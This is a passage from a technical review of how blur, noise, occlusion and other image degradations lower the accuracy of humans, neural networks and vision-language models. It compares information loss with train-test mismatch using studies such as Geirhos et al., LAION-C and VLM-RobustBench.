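People's accuracy fell faster under blur than under noise, whereas the networks' fell faster under noise. If accuracy depended only on the information left in the images, the same degradation should have been harder for both, so at least one of them must have lost accuracy for another reason.

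Dodge and Karam's scoring method probably favoured people over the networks. Each picture first appeared at its strongest degradation. If the answer was right, they counted all milder versions as right too, and if it was wrong, a milder version appeared later. Someone guessing at random among the ten breeds would score on average 10% at the strongest level, 19% at the next and 41% at the fifth. Participants who noticed that only misidentified pictures came back could also rule out their earlier answers, which would raise the score from guessing at the fifth level to 50%. The networks went through the same procedure, but a network that always gives the same answer gains nothing from a second try. Only the results at the strongest level are free of this problem.

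A second experiment used the same scoring but a much shorter display. Dodge and Karam (2017), in *Can the early human visual system compete with Deep Neural Networks?*, showed each picture for 100 milliseconds, too short for eye movements. Eight people sorted animal pictures into eight easy classes and classified 99.3% of the clean ones correctly. Even with this brief view, they greatly outperformed networks trained only on clean images when the pictures were blurred or noisy. Networks trained on degraded images came close to them at most levels, but people were still ahead at the strongest levels, where the scoring is fair.

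A short display can only make the task harder for people, so it strengthens the argument. Two other features of the 2017 noise experiment do the same. Geirhos and colleagues counted missed responses, about 1.2% of trials across their experiments, as errors. They also mixed all noise levels at random, which they believe made the task harder for people than testing one level at a time.

Dodge and Karam also raised an objection about experience. Geirhos and colleagues compared people with networks that had never trained on distorted images, but people may have seen many in their lives, through fog, rain, dirty windows or poor eyesight. The comparison is therefore unfair as a contest between the human visual system and a type of network. Geirhos and colleagues reply that people also did much better on eidolons, which people are very unlikely to have seen before.

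*The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* (2022) compared age groups and found that young children were already essentially as robust as adults. This suggests that robustness doesn't take decades of visual experience to develop. Experience could still explain it, since young children have already seen plenty of blurred and half-hidden objects.

Practice at recognising degraded images doesn't weaken the argument about information, because someone who has practised reading blurred text can still read only what the blur has left. Experience would undermine the argument only if participants remembered the particular photographs, because their answers would then rest on information that isn't in the degraded images. It therefore matters that nobody in the Geirhos experiments saw a photograph twice, and that Dodge and Karam showed the most degraded version first.

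Experience does matter in explaining the mismatch loss, because the networks may have lacked suitable training rather than some ability built into the human brain. In the 2018 study, networks trained on a particular degradation beat people on it. That result belongs with the evidence on retraining in the next section.

### What follows when people fail

Human accuracy shows only the minimum amount of information in an image. In the 2017 contrast test, people, AlexNet and GoogLeNet were all at chance level at 1% of the original contrast, but VGG-16 still identified 17.5% of the objects, nearly three times chance. A test of people alone would have missed the information that remained. At that contrast, all the pixel values lie within about 1% of the brightness range, so the differences between them are very hard to see on a screen, but a program can read them as numbers.

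Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, used human performance to put different degradations on a common scale. Their data come from the Geirhos group's experiments and cover 65 combinations of degradation and severity. They convert each accuracy a into log(a / (1 − a)), which spreads out values near 0 and 1, and then calculate

Δ = (average on degraded images − average on clean images) / standard deviation on clean images

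A more negative Δ means that people found the images harder. Δ provides a common unit, which ImageNet-C's severity levels lack, but it measures difficulty for people rather than information removed.

People performed significantly above chance in 54 of the 65 conditions, so those images must still contain some information about the label. Xu and colleagues suggest that images in the hardest group of conditions, where people performed at chance, contain "little or no recognisable information". That may be true for people, but VGG-16's result at 1% contrast shows why it need not be true for every observer.

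The difference between people and machines can also be misleading, because it partly depends on whose failures were used to choose the images. In a 2016 experiment, Ullman and colleagues cropped or shrank photographs step by step until most people failed to identify the object. At the last step, the share of people who succeeded fell by an average of 71 percentage points, while the accuracy of computer vision algorithms fell by only 14. The experimenters concluded that people rely on features that the algorithms don't use, but they had chosen the images by where people failed. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) describes a later experiment that chose its crops by where a neural network failed. In that experiment, the network's accuracy fell by a moderately large amount, and people's fell only a little.

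### LAION-C and the loss of the human lead

By 2021, the title of a further comparison was *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021). In 2025, Li and colleagues found that the best models had caught up with people or overtaken them. Because networks trained on web images have already met blur and noise, the team designed six artificial distortions for LAION-C that are unlikely to occur online:

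- Mosaic replaces each tile of a grid with a small photograph of similar average colour.
- Glitched shifts parts of the picture sideways and pulls its colour channels apart.
- Vertical lines redraws the picture as short line segments in its original colours.
- Geometric shapes covers it with 150 to 1,000 circles, squares, stars and other figures.
- Stickers pastes 100 to 1,200 small patches from other photographs over it.
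- Luminance checkerboard makes alternate squares of a grid brighter and darker.

Each distortion has five levels, which the team adjusted so that either people or a mid-sized network would do no better than chance on the hardest. The test set contains 131,040 images in 16 categories similar but not identical to those of 2018. Nineteen students gave 11,400 answers in a laboratory. They had 2.5 seconds to view each picture, over twelve times as long as in the earlier experiments, and could earn a bonus for high accuracy. The team also tested 58 vision models and two general vision-language models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

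The table gives average accuracy over the five levels. EVA and EVA-02 are large networks that learned to fill in hidden parts of pictures before training on labelled ones.

| Distortion | Average person | Best person | EVA | EVA-02 | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8% | 58.0% | 48.8% | 53.6% | 42.8% | 34.9% | 28.0% |
| Glitched | 71.0% | 78.7% | 70.8% | 78.2% | 65.1% | 46.2% | 20.8% |
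| Vertical lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 53.6% | 58.2% | 45.4% | 37.0% | 18.8% |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% | 76.4% | 54.2% | 60.9% | 21.2% |
| Stickers | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% | 40.6% | 36.5% | 38.1% | 7.0% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 53.1% | 63.4% | 97.2% | 93.6% | 80.1% | 84.4% | 23.4% |
| All six | 47.0% | 55.2% | 67.5% | 66.8% | 54.1% | 50.2% | 19.9% |

EVA-02 beat the average person on all six distortions and the best person on four. GPT-4o beat the average person overall but not on mosaics or glitched pictures. The best person varied by distortion, and each participant apparently saw only two of the six, so each best score is the highest among about six people. Participants saw 300 pictures in a row with the same distortion and could get used to it, while the models' weights stayed fixed, so the conditions didn't obviously favour the models.

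This reversal does not weaken the argument against ResNet-50. The average person identified 47.0% of the objects and ResNet-50 identified 19.9%, so the images still contained much information that ResNet-50 failed to use. EVA's 67.5% strengthens this argument, since any more accurate observer, human or machine, is evidence that the information was there.

The same argument applies to people. On the luminance checkerboard, the average person was wrong 46.9% of the time and EVA only 2.8%. An ideal classifier would lose at most 2.8 points of accuracy there, so nearly all of people's errors were avoidable. Estimates of information loss based on human accuracy can therefore be much too high.

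For the best networks, however, the second step of the argument no longer holds on most of these distortions. EVA got 46.6% of the sticker pictures wrong, but people did worse, so human performance can't show whether those errors were avoidable. Li and colleagues therefore retrained a network on the distortions to check that the images could be classified correctly at all, which tests the second consequence of the claim.

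Stickers hide about 66% of the object at the weakest level and 92% at the strongest. Li and colleagues suspect that networks identify the class from the background that remains visible, which may explain some of their success. Background counts as label information under the definition used here, because water around a hidden object makes "boat" more probable. But a correct answer based on water isn't evidence that the boat is still recognisable. People might also do better if told to rely on the background, but the experiment didn't test this.

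Stickers also add false evidence. GPT-4o's mistakes on these pictures typically came from the contents of the pasted patches. In one mosaic, many tiles showed butterflies, and GPT-4o answered "butterfly" although the whole picture showed fruit.

### Whether people and models make the same mistakes

Two observers with equal accuracy may still fail on different pictures. Li and colleagues measured this by error consistency:

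κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of pictures on which both observers are right or both are wrong, and p_e is the share expected if their errors were unrelated. If two observers are each right 60% of the time, p_e = 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. If they agree on 76% of pictures, κ = (0.76 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52) = 0.5. A κ of 1 means that they fail on exactly the same pictures.

Li and colleagues give the range of κ between people and models as 0 to 0.4 in one place and 0.15 to 0.45 in another. If missing information were the only cause of errors, people and models would both choose the most probable class for each picture and fail on the same ones, so κ would be near 1. The much lower values suggest that people, models or both miss available information, but they don't prove it, because two ideal observers can also disagree when a picture leaves two classes equally probable.

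Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern in the older human data. People's errors agreed more with other people's than with any model's, so variation between individuals can't fully explain the difference between people's errors and models' errors. The vision-language models were the most consistently similar to people. Models typically did better than people on the easiest images, but people often still outperformed them under strong blur.

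## Whether training on degraded images restores accuracy

Retraining a classifier may show whether degraded images still contain enough information to classify them, even when both people and the original classifier fail. Comparing people with the classifier cannot show this. A matched classifier, one trained on the same degradation, is tested on the same images as the fixed classifier. If it gets more of them right, the images must still contain useful information that the fixed classifier missed.

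### What retraining can prove

Write M(s) for the accuracy of the matched classifier at severity s. If the fixed classifier was ideal on clean images, then

mismatch loss ≥ M(s) − A(s)

information loss ≤ A(0) − M(s)

The first line is the accuracy that retraining regains, and the second is the accuracy that stays missing. The cautious bound used for people also applies, with M(s) in place of human accuracy:

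mismatch loss ≥ [A(0) − A(s)] − [100% − M(s)]

The limit on information loss is only an upper limit, because a matched classifier with more or better training might lower it.

Retraining teaches the network what blurred dogs look like in general, much as practice helps people read blurred text. This doesn't weaken the argument, as long as the test photographs weren't in the training set.

### One network for each degradation

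In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues trained several ResNet-50 networks from scratch on the 16 everyday categories, using about a fifth of ImageNet. Each network had 16 outputs. One was trained only on ordinary colour photographs and serves here as the fixed classifier. It scored 96.7% on such photographs, compared with 88.5% for people. Each of the others was trained on images with one kind of degradation, at severities drawn at random from the levels used in the tests.

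These networks trained for 100 passes through their training images. A second series trained for 200 passes, with half of the images showing uniform noise and the other half a second degradation, except that the network for uniform noise trained only on uniform noise. The table gives accuracy at one intermediate severity, and the last column applies the cautious bound to the better of the two matched networks.

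| Degradation | Fixed | Matched, 100 passes | Matched, 200 passes | People | Mismatch loss, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast reduced to 5% | 13.1% | 89.4% | 95.1% | 47.6% | 78.7 points |
| Gaussian blur, σ = 7 | 21.1% | 92.6% | 94.3% | 49.8% | 69.9 points |
| High-pass filtering | 18.9% | 78.4% | 87.2% | 48.5% | 65.0 points |
| Uniform noise, w = 0.35 | 6.2% | 80.3% | 89.8% | 45.6% | 80.3 points |
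| Salt-and-pepper noise, 20% of pixels | 6.1% | 79.4% | 89.6% | not tested | 80.2 points |
| Phase noise, 90° | 23.3% | 81.4% | 87.4% | 57.4% | 60.8 points |
| Rotation by 90° | 36.5% | 89.0% | 89.0% | 78.5% | 49.2 points |

On pictures with uniform noise, the fixed network's accuracy fell 90.5 points, from 96.7% to 6.2%, which is chance level. A matched network got 89.8% of the same kind of pictures right, so information loss accounts for at most 10.2 of the 90.5 points and mismatch loss for at least 80.3. The noisy pictures were also grey and low in contrast, so the split covers all three changes together. If human accuracy on these pictures were used instead of the matched network's, the lower bound on mismatch loss would be only 36.1 points.

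The matched networks were more accurate than people on every degradation tested on both. In Dodge and Karam's retraining experiment, networks trained on a few hundred degraded photographs improved but remained less accurate than people.

Longer training also raised accuracy. After 100 passes, the network trained on uniform noise scored 80.3%, so lost information could have accounted for up to 19.7 points of error. Another 100 passes roughly halved the error, and nobody knows how much further it would fall with more training.

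Rotation illustrates how loose the limit can be. Turning a picture by 90° removes no information, because turning it back restores every pixel. Yet the matched network scored 89.0%, 7.7 points below the fixed network's score on upright photographs. All of that shortfall must come from the network or its training, which had to cover four orientations at once. For blur, contrast and both kinds of noise, the better matched network fell short by less, between 1.6 and 7.1 points, so the results are compatible with no information loss at these severities.

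### Training that doesn't carry over

A network that has learned to cope with one kind of noise can still be helpless against another:

| Training images | Clean colour | Uniform noise | Salt-and-pepper noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean colour photographs | 96.7% | 6.2% | 6.1% |
| Uniform noise | 8.1% | 80.3% | 6.2% |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 10.4% | 10.2% | 79.4% |
| Everything except uniform noise | 95.5% | 11.0% | 78.6% |
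| Everything except salt-and-pepper noise | 95.9% | 71.5% | 13.6% |

The last two networks each trained on eight kinds of image, including clean ones, and did well on all eight. On the one kind of noise left out of their training, they scored 11.0% and 13.6%, closer to chance (6.25%) than to the score of a network trained on that noise. Salt-and-pepper and uniform noise look much alike to people, but they change individual pixels differently. Salt-and-pepper noise at this setting leaves four pixels in five unchanged, while uniform noise shifts nearly all of them a little, so a network that has learned to disregard extreme values has learned nothing useful about uniform noise. Geirhos and colleagues did not test this explanation.

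Training on one degradation sometimes raised accuracy on another and sometimes lowered it. The network trained on blur, for example, scored 46.6% under phase noise, twice the fixed network's score.

In the second row of the table, the network trained on uniform noise recognised 80.3% of noisy grey pictures but only 8.1% of clean colour photographs. The clean photographs contain at least as much information, since the noisy pictures can be made from them. Degrading the photographs this way would raise this network's accuracy by about 72 percentage points. This shows that accuracy depends heavily on whether the test images resemble the training images, even when the unfamiliar images are cleaner. It isn't a direct counterexample to the claim that accuracy follows information, because that claim, as defined earlier, covers only classifiers that do well on clean images.

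### Blur and the size of the picture

Vasiljevic and colleagues asked directly whether blurred pictures lack the information needed to classify them. They took VGG-16, which others had trained on sharp ImageNet photographs, and continued its training for three passes on various mixtures of sharp and blurred ones. This is called fine-tuning, and it is much cheaper than starting again. Their main degradation was defocus blur, which averages all pixels within a disc. They scaled every picture to 384 pixels on its shorter side before blurring it, so that a radius of 8 pixels meant the same for each. Top-5 accuracy on new photographs was as follows:

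| Images used for fine-tuning | Sharp | Defocus, radius 8 | Camera shake | Horizontal motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 90.88% | 60.97% | 69.02% | 83.32% |
| Defocus of radius 8 only | 16.10% | 88.43% | 60.52% | 28.02% |
| Sharp and four strengths of defocus | 90.59% | 87.01% | 80.78% | 80.66% |
| Sharp and camera shake | 90.56% | 82.36% | 88.84% | 88.52% |

The strongest defocus lowered the original network's accuracy by 29.9 points, and fine-tuning on that blur alone recovered 27.5 of them. The cautious bound is weaker here because it counts VGG-16's ordinary mistakes on sharp photographs as losses from blur. Even so, at least 18.3 of the 29.9 points were mismatch loss.

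The network trained only on blurred pictures did badly on sharp ones, just as the network trained on noise did badly on clean ones. Adding sharp pictures to the training set avoided this, but lowered accuracy on blurred pictures by less than two points. Training on one kind of blur also helped with some other kinds, unlike training on one kind of noise. Training on camera shake raised accuracy on defocus by 21 points. However, training on defocus slightly lowered accuracy on horizontal motion blur, perhaps because motion blur removes detail in only one direction.

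The experiment also gives an estimate in bits. Cross-entropy is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that a network gives to the correct class. It can't be lower than the true remaining uncertainty about the label, so subtracting it from the initial uncertainty gives a minimum for the label information. With 1,000 equally frequent classes the initial uncertainty is 9.97 bits. Assuming that the team used natural logarithms, as is usual, its figures convert to these minimum values:

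- Original network on sharp photographs: 8.2 bits.
- Original network under the strongest defocus: 4.4 bits.
- Network fine-tuned on the defocus mixture, under the same blur: 7.5 bits.

Judging by the original network, blur seemed to remove almost half of the information. Most of it was still there.

The team also tested VGG-16, without retraining it, on the same blurred pictures at different sizes. Under the strongest defocus, it classified 22.52% correctly when the shorter side was 512 pixels and 60.97% when it was 256, although its accuracy on sharp photographs was almost equal at the two sizes. Enlarging a blurred picture spreads the blur over more pixels, while the network's filters stay the same size. Shrinking a picture can't add information, so the extra 38 points lost at the larger size were avoidable.

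The team also ran a deblurring program, giving it the exact shape of the blur. It took about four minutes per picture and raised the original network's accuracy from 61.57% to 87.00% on a sample of the test photographs. Fine-tuning on the defocus mixture gave 87.15% on the same sample.

Vasiljevic and colleagues compared the fine-tuned network's responses to a sharp and a blurred copy of one photograph. The early layers responded differently to the two copies, but the differences had mostly gone by the last pooling layer, which summarises small neighbourhoods of responses. In the original network, they persisted through all the layers. One photograph is thin evidence, but it suggests that the fine-tuned network learns to produce similar later responses from different early ones, rather than undoing the blur at the start.

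These results also count against the earlier suggestion that a network might be able to use only fine texture. VGG-16 recovered to within 2.5 points of its score on sharp photographs, so it can evidently use coarser features when trained to. It might not recover as well from the heaviest blur in the study, a Gaussian with σ = 8. That blur cut the original network's accuracy to 17.39%, and the fine-tuning experiments didn't include it.

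Retraining worked less well for segmentation, where a network assigns a class to every pixel. The score, which measures how well the predicted regions overlap the true ones, fell from 70.0% on sharp pictures to 23.1% under the strongest defocus, and fine-tuning raised it only to 43.0%. Fine-tuning regained roughly two fifths of the loss both near boundaries and over the whole picture. Vasiljevic and colleagues suggest that blur harms this task more because it smears the boundaries between objects. That is plausible, since a dog can be recognizable in a blurred picture even when its outline is unclear. But if missing boundary detail were the main obstacle, the share regained near boundaries should have been smaller.

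### Faces of mixed quality

In *Quality Classified Image Analysis with Application to Face Detection and Recognition*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) ran a similar experiment on faces, using JPEG compression and low resolution. They first shrank a collection of pictures from 512 by 512 pixels to 40 by 40 and trained one face detector on each version. Each detector did well on pictures at the resolution it was trained on and worse on the others. Even the detector trained on low-resolution pictures did worse on high-resolution ones. They concluded that image quality matters less than whether the training and test images have similar quality.

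For a more realistic test, they gave each picture a random kind and strength of degradation and compared three ways of training:

| Training images | Face detection (average precision) | Face recognition (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| High quality only | 0.729 | 61.4% |
| Mixed qualities | 0.910 | 63.43% |
| Separate networks for each quality | 0.956 | 65.65% |

Their conclusion fits the detection results well. For recognition, the gain was only about four points, and one likely reason is that the images had lost more of the information needed for the task. The strongest setting reduced a picture to 8 by 8 pixels, which may still show that there is a face, but not which of 10,575 people it belongs to. The small gain doesn't prove this, because the recognition networks may also have needed more training examples at each level of image quality.

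Separate networks are useful only if the system can choose the right one for each image. Yang and colleagues trained another network to identify the type and severity of degradation from the image itself. It told good, compressed and low-resolution images apart 99.9% of the time and usually estimated the severity closely. Combining the five most suitable detectors then gave a detection score of 0.960, slightly above that of a single detector chosen with full knowledge of the image quality. A system can therefore often detect how an image was degraded and use that to reduce the mismatch.

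### Adapting without labels

A network can sometimes regain accuracy without seeing a single labelled degraded image. The method relies on batch normalisation, a step in many networks that keeps the responses of each filter on a standard scale. If z is a filter's response, the step computes

z′ = (z − μ) / σ

where μ is the filter's average response and σ the standard deviation. During training, the network calculates both from the current batch of images. Afterwards it normally uses stored values that describe the clean training set. Noise or blur changes the typical responses, so the stored values no longer fit and later layers receive numbers on the wrong scale.

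The remedy is to recalculate μ and σ on degraded images without changing the weights. In the earlier example, setting 50 pixels to −1 shifted the average total from 0 to −50. Subtracting the new average makes the old threshold of zero work again, and the recalculation needs no class labels.

In *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020) recalculated ResNet-50's normalisation values on all 50,000 ImageNet-C images of each degradation and severity. This raised its average accuracy on the degraded images from 39.2% to 50.7%. In *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found a similar rise, from 39.2% to 48.7%, and report that a few images, such as 32, are enough. ResNet-50 loses about 37 points on ImageNet-C, so changing only its normalisation values recovers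 almost a third of the loss.

With few images, the new averages are unreliable. Schneider and colleagues therefore blend them with the stored ones:

μ = (N · μ_stored + n · μ_new) / (N + n)

Here n is the number of degraded images, and N sets how much weight the stored value keeps. The same weights apply to the variances. With N = 16 and a single degraded image, the new value has a weight of only 1/17, but ResNet-50's mean corruption error still fell from 76.7% to 71.4%. With all images it fell to 62.2%. The method assumes that the images in a batch share a degradation, as they might for a car driving through a sandstorm, so it would work less well on a stream of images with unrelated degradations.

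Adaptation also helped networks that had been trained on artificially altered photographs to make them more robust. It raised the accuracy of the best ResNet-50 of this kind from 58.1% to 64.5%, which is 25 points above the ordinary ResNet-50's 39.2% on the same test images.

The gain disappeared for networks that had first trained on 3.5 billion Instagram pictures. For one of them, adaptation changed the mean corruption error only from 51.7% to 51.6%, and for a larger one it raised the error from 45.7% to 47.3%. Web images like these probably already include blur and noise, which leaves less mismatch for adaptation to correct. The remaining errors could still come from mismatch rather than lost information, since recalculating averages is only one way to reduce mismatch.

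Fuchs, Knoll and Pernkopf (2021) point out in *Distribution Mismatch Correction for Improved Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* that changing μ and σ can only shift and stretch the responses. If noise changes the shape of their distribution, for instance by adding a few extreme values, the responses can have the right average and spread and still be unlike any seen in training. Their method sorts the responses in a layer by size and moves each towards the typical value for its rank on clean images. A second step pulls the responses back towards their original values, so that the correction doesn't destroy the pattern across the picture. They report higher accuracy under intense degradations, again without retraining.

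Schneider and colleagues also measured how far each degradation moves a network's averages and spreads from their stored values. Larger shifts went with more errors, especially among degradations of the same type. But stronger degradations also remove more information, so this correlation would appear whether the shifts or the lost information caused the errors. The gain in accuracy from correcting the shifts is much better evidence that the shifts cause errors.

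### Retraining on partly covered pictures

For occlusion, the corresponding experiment covers part of every picture, trains a new network on the covered pictures and measures its accuracy on new ones. Researchers who study which pixels matter to a classifier call this remove-and-retrain. Without retraining, the patch itself can lower accuracy, as the black shapes in Karahan and colleagues' study probably did. Retraining lets the network adapt to the patch, so any remaining loss is more likely to come from the hidden pixels.

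Accuracy after retraining can mislead when the position or shape of the covering depends on the picture. Suppose a program finds the snake or ball in each photograph and paints over exactly that object in grey. No pixel of the object remains, but a retrained network could learn to tell a long, winding grey patch from a round one and be right nearly every time. An experimenter might then wrongly conclude that the covered pixels were unimportant.

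If R is the shape and position of the covering and V the visible part of the picture, the information in the covered picture is

I(V, R; Y) = I(R; Y) + I(V; Y | R)

The first term on the right is the information that the covering itself provides. It is zero when the covering is always in the same place, or when its position is random and independent of the picture.

The bound on mismatch loss still holds despite such a leak, because the covering's outline is part of the image and any observer may use it. But the leak changes what the result means, since a tree in front of a real car doesn't trace the car's outline. The face experiments could have the same problem if repeated with retraining, because their coverings followed the layout of each face. Two dark ellipses over the eyes, for example, may still show how far apart the eyes are.

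### Whether LAION-C can be solved

LAION-C places its stickers at random positions, which avoids the leak. To check that all six distortions left enough information for classification, Li and colleagues used a large vision transformer, a network that processes a picture as a sequence of patches. It had already been trained on two billion web images and on ImageNet. They fine-tuned it on more than 336,000 distorted ImageNet training photographs, then tested it on the benchmark.

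| Distortion | Before | After | Points regained | Points still missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% | 35.4 | 19.2 |
| Vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% | 42.4 | 6.2 |
| Glitched | 69.8% | 96.8% | 27.0 | 3.0 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 88.2% | 97.8% | 9.6 | 2.0 |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% | 25.4 | 10.0 |
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% | 42.8 | 32.4 |

The last column is measured from the network's original accuracy on undistorted photographs, 99.8%. Because that is almost perfect, the simple and cautious bounds are nearly equal here. For every distortion, more than half of the loss was mismatch loss. The geometric shapes cover between 62% and 93% of the object, depending on the level, yet the fine-tuned network still classified about nine in ten objects correctly.

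The fine-tuned network scored 67.4% on stickers, 14 points higher than EVA, so at least 14 points of EVA's loss were avoidable. The comparison with people couldn't show this.

The fine-tuned scores are lower limits on the best achievable accuracy, although Li and colleagues describe them as an upper bound that no normal model can be expected to reach. In their own results, a smaller vision transformer scored 98.6% on the luminance checkerboard without fine-tuning on it, slightly more than the fine-tuned network's 97.8%. The fine-tuned scores may still be a reasonable target for models that haven't seen the distortions.

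They also suspect that the fine-tuned network relies on cues that people wouldn't use, but such cues still count as label information.

At the hardest level of vertical lines, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 19.4% to 90.0%, so almost all of the loss there was mismatch loss. At the hardest level of the mosaic, it raised accuracy only from 14.7% to 47.7%. The tiles at that level are apparently 28 pixels wide, which would reduce a picture of 224 by 224 pixels to 64 patches that match the original only in average colour. Different objects can produce nearly the same 64 colours, so part of the remaining loss is probably information loss that training can't reverse. The size of that part is unknown, because more careful fine-tuning might raise accuracy further.

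## Whether the size of the loss follows the amount removed

If missing information explained the whole loss of accuracy, alterations that remove equal amounts of information would lower accuracy equally, and reversible alterations would not lower it at all. Reversible alterations are the simpler test. Pairs of alterations are also useful when a program could turn the first altered picture into the second, as with the covered mouth and the scarf.

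### Flips, negatives and blur in current models

The widest recent test is VLM-RobustBench, which Saxena and colleagues published in March 2026. They tested 11 open-weight vision-language models (models that anyone can download), with 4 to 30 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions about altered pictures. They used 49 alterations, 42 at three severities each and 7 with no severity setting, for a total of 133 conditions. The questions are a fifth of two existing sets: 869 from MMBench, which asks about what pictures show, and 532 from MMMU-Pro, which resembles a university exam. A later version covers 15 models, including GPT-5.4-mini, and reports the same main findings.

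The table gives the average loss for the nine models that answered without reasoning first. Glass blur imitates frosted glass by moving pixels to random nearby positions and smoothing the result.

| Alteration | Reversible | Loss on MMBench (points) | Loss on MMMU-Pro (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical flip | yes | 10.3 | 4.2 |
| Colour inversion | yes | 10.1 | 1.4 |
| Glass blur, weakest setting | no | 8.1 | 5.5 |
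| Horizontal flip | yes | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| Swapped colour channels | yes | 3.2 | 0.0 |
| Conversion to grey | no | 3.2 | 0.4 |

Colour inversion removes no more information than the sign reversal in the worked example, yet it lowered the MMBench score by 10.1 points. The vertical flip lowered that score more than 39 of the 42 graded alterations did at their strongest setting.

Several alterations that discard a lot of information lower accuracy less than this. Shrinking a picture to 15% of its size leaves about 2% of its pixels, if the factor applies to both width and height, yet it lowered accuracy by only 7.4 points on average (weighting the published figures for each model family by its number of models). Strong JPEG compression lowered the accuracy of the three Qwen3-VL models by 0.3 points. Accuracy fell by 3.2 points both when pictures were converted to grey, which discards all colour,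 and when their colour channels were swapped, which discards none.

These comparisons need care, because an alteration can change the right answer to a question. If a question asks what is above the table, a vertical flip changes what the picture shows there, but Saxena and colleagues still marked answers against the original key. Inversion does the same to questions about colour. An observer who noticed the flip could undo it and recover the original answer, but a model that correctly describes the altered picture hasn't made a recognition error.

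Under the vertical flip, 12.4% of answers went from right to wrong. For changed positions to explain all of them, at least one question in eight would have to depend on what is above what. That seems high for a general set of questions, so some of the loss is probably real error, though how much is unknown. Upside-down writing probably adds to the loss.

Naming objects avoids the difficulty, because a chair lying on its side is still a chair. Rotating images by 90° lowered the accuracy of Geirhos and colleagues' fixed network by 60 points, and this drop is therefore stronger evidence against the claim than the flips are.

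Occlusion caused a fairly small loss by comparison in VLM-RobustBench. At its strongest setting, a block over the centre of the picture, with a size setting of 0.5, lowered Qwen3-VL-30B's MMBench score by 5.7 points. The weakest glass blur, with a smoothing width of half a pixel, lowered the same model's score by 5.6. The block may well have removed more of the evidence, but nobody has measured how much label information either one removed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

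### Why enlargement may not be lossless

The largest losses in the study came from "upsampling", which enlarges a picture by a factor of 1.5, 3 or 6. At factor 6, it lowered accuracy on MMBench by an average of 31 points across the nine models, with individual losses between 26 and 34 points. Enlarging a picture seems to preserve the original pixels in some form. If so, the alteration that lowered accuracy most would be reversible.

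But the published settings give only the enlargement factor and the word "interpolation", not the size of the finished picture. If the program cropped the enlarged picture to its original dimensions, only 1/36 of the scene, or just under 3%, would remain at factor 6, compared with 11% at factor 3 and 44% at factor 1.5. The Qwen3-VL models lost 28.7, 13.1 and 2.3 points at those three factors, which would fit such a crop.

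Saxena and colleagues suspect that interpolation artefacts cause the loss in accuracy. However, shrinking also involves resampling, and it lowered accuracy far less. Until the final picture size is known, upsampling shouldn't count as evidence that lossless changes lower accuracy. The same caution applies to the study's conclusion that resampling is a special weakness of these models.

### Dividing the loss by what the picture contributes

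A loss of ten points means more on a test where pictures matter little. To allow for this, the study also puts the questions to each model without their pictures. The visual gain is the accuracy that the picture adds, and the relative corruption error is the share of that gain which an alteration destroys:

visual gain = accuracy with clean picture − accuracy without picture

relative corruption error = (accuracy with clean picture − accuracy with altered picture) / visual gain

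Hendrycks and Dietterich used the same name for a different score, which compares a network's losses with AlexNet's. No reference network enters here.

Qwen3-VL-4B scored 88.4% on MMBench with clean pictures and has a visual gain of 48.2 points, so it would score about 40% without pictures. Its worst loss was 26.3 points, under upsampling by a factor of 6. The relative corruption error is 26.3/48.2, or 55%, so the altered pictures raised the model's score less than half as much as the clean ones did.

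Pictures add an average of 46.7 points on MMBench but only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro. The vertical flip lowers scores by an average of 10.3 points on MMBench, which is 22% of the gain from pictures, and by 4.2 points on MMMU-Pro, which is 35%. For horizontal flips, the figures are 15% and 30%. Relative to what the pictures contribute, flips therefore did more harm on MMMU-Pro's exam questions, perhaps because exam pictures often contain diagrams and labels. Saxena and colleagues conclude from the losses in points that spatial changes harm perception far more than reasoning.

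Relative corruption error exceeds 100% when a model does worse with the altered picture than with none. This happened to Qwen3-VL-4B twice on MMMU-Pro. Missing information alone can't cause this, because an observer that gained nothing from a picture could ignore it and answer from the text. The altered picture must have misled the model, unless the result was chance. Chance is a real possibility, since the losses were only 7.4 points and the visual gain was even smaller.

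The score rescales accuracy, so it doesn't measure how much information an alteration removed. For example, a vertical flip lowers the visual gain on MMBench by 22%, even though it removes none of the label information.

### Stronger settings that cost less

If accuracy followed information, a setting that removes more should never be the cheaper one. Solarisation, a photographic effect, offers a strict test. It inverts every pixel value at or above a threshold and leaves darker values alone:

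I′(x, y) = I(x, y) if I(x, y) < t; 255 − I(x, y) if I(x, y) ≥ t

The study treats a lower threshold as more severe because more pixels change. With t = 128, a pixel value of 200 becomes 55 and a pixel at 55 stays at 55, so the two can no longer be told apart. Every other result is ambiguous in the same way. With t = 64, only results from 0 to 63 are ambiguous, and a result of 100, for example, can only have come from 155.

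Anyone who has a picture solarised at 64 can solarise it again at 128, and the outcome is exactly the picture that a single solarisation at 128 would have given. The same works for a picture solarised at 200. The middle setting therefore contains no more information than either of the others, and by the data processing inequality an ideal observer can't do better on it. The models did:

| Threshold | Qwen3-VL, loss on MMBench | InternVL3.5, loss on MMBench |
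|---|---|---|
| 200 ("low") | 5.5 points | 6.9 points |
| 128 ("mid") | 5.0 points | 6.7 points |
| 64 ("high") | 9.0 points | 12.9 points |

The differences between the top two rows are too small to matter. At the strongest setting, however, solarising the pictures again first would have reduced the loss by 4 points for the Qwen3-VL models and 6 points for the InternVL3.5 models, so at least that much of the loss was avoidable. Pictures solarised at 64 look more like full negatives, so questions about colour may again be part of the reason.

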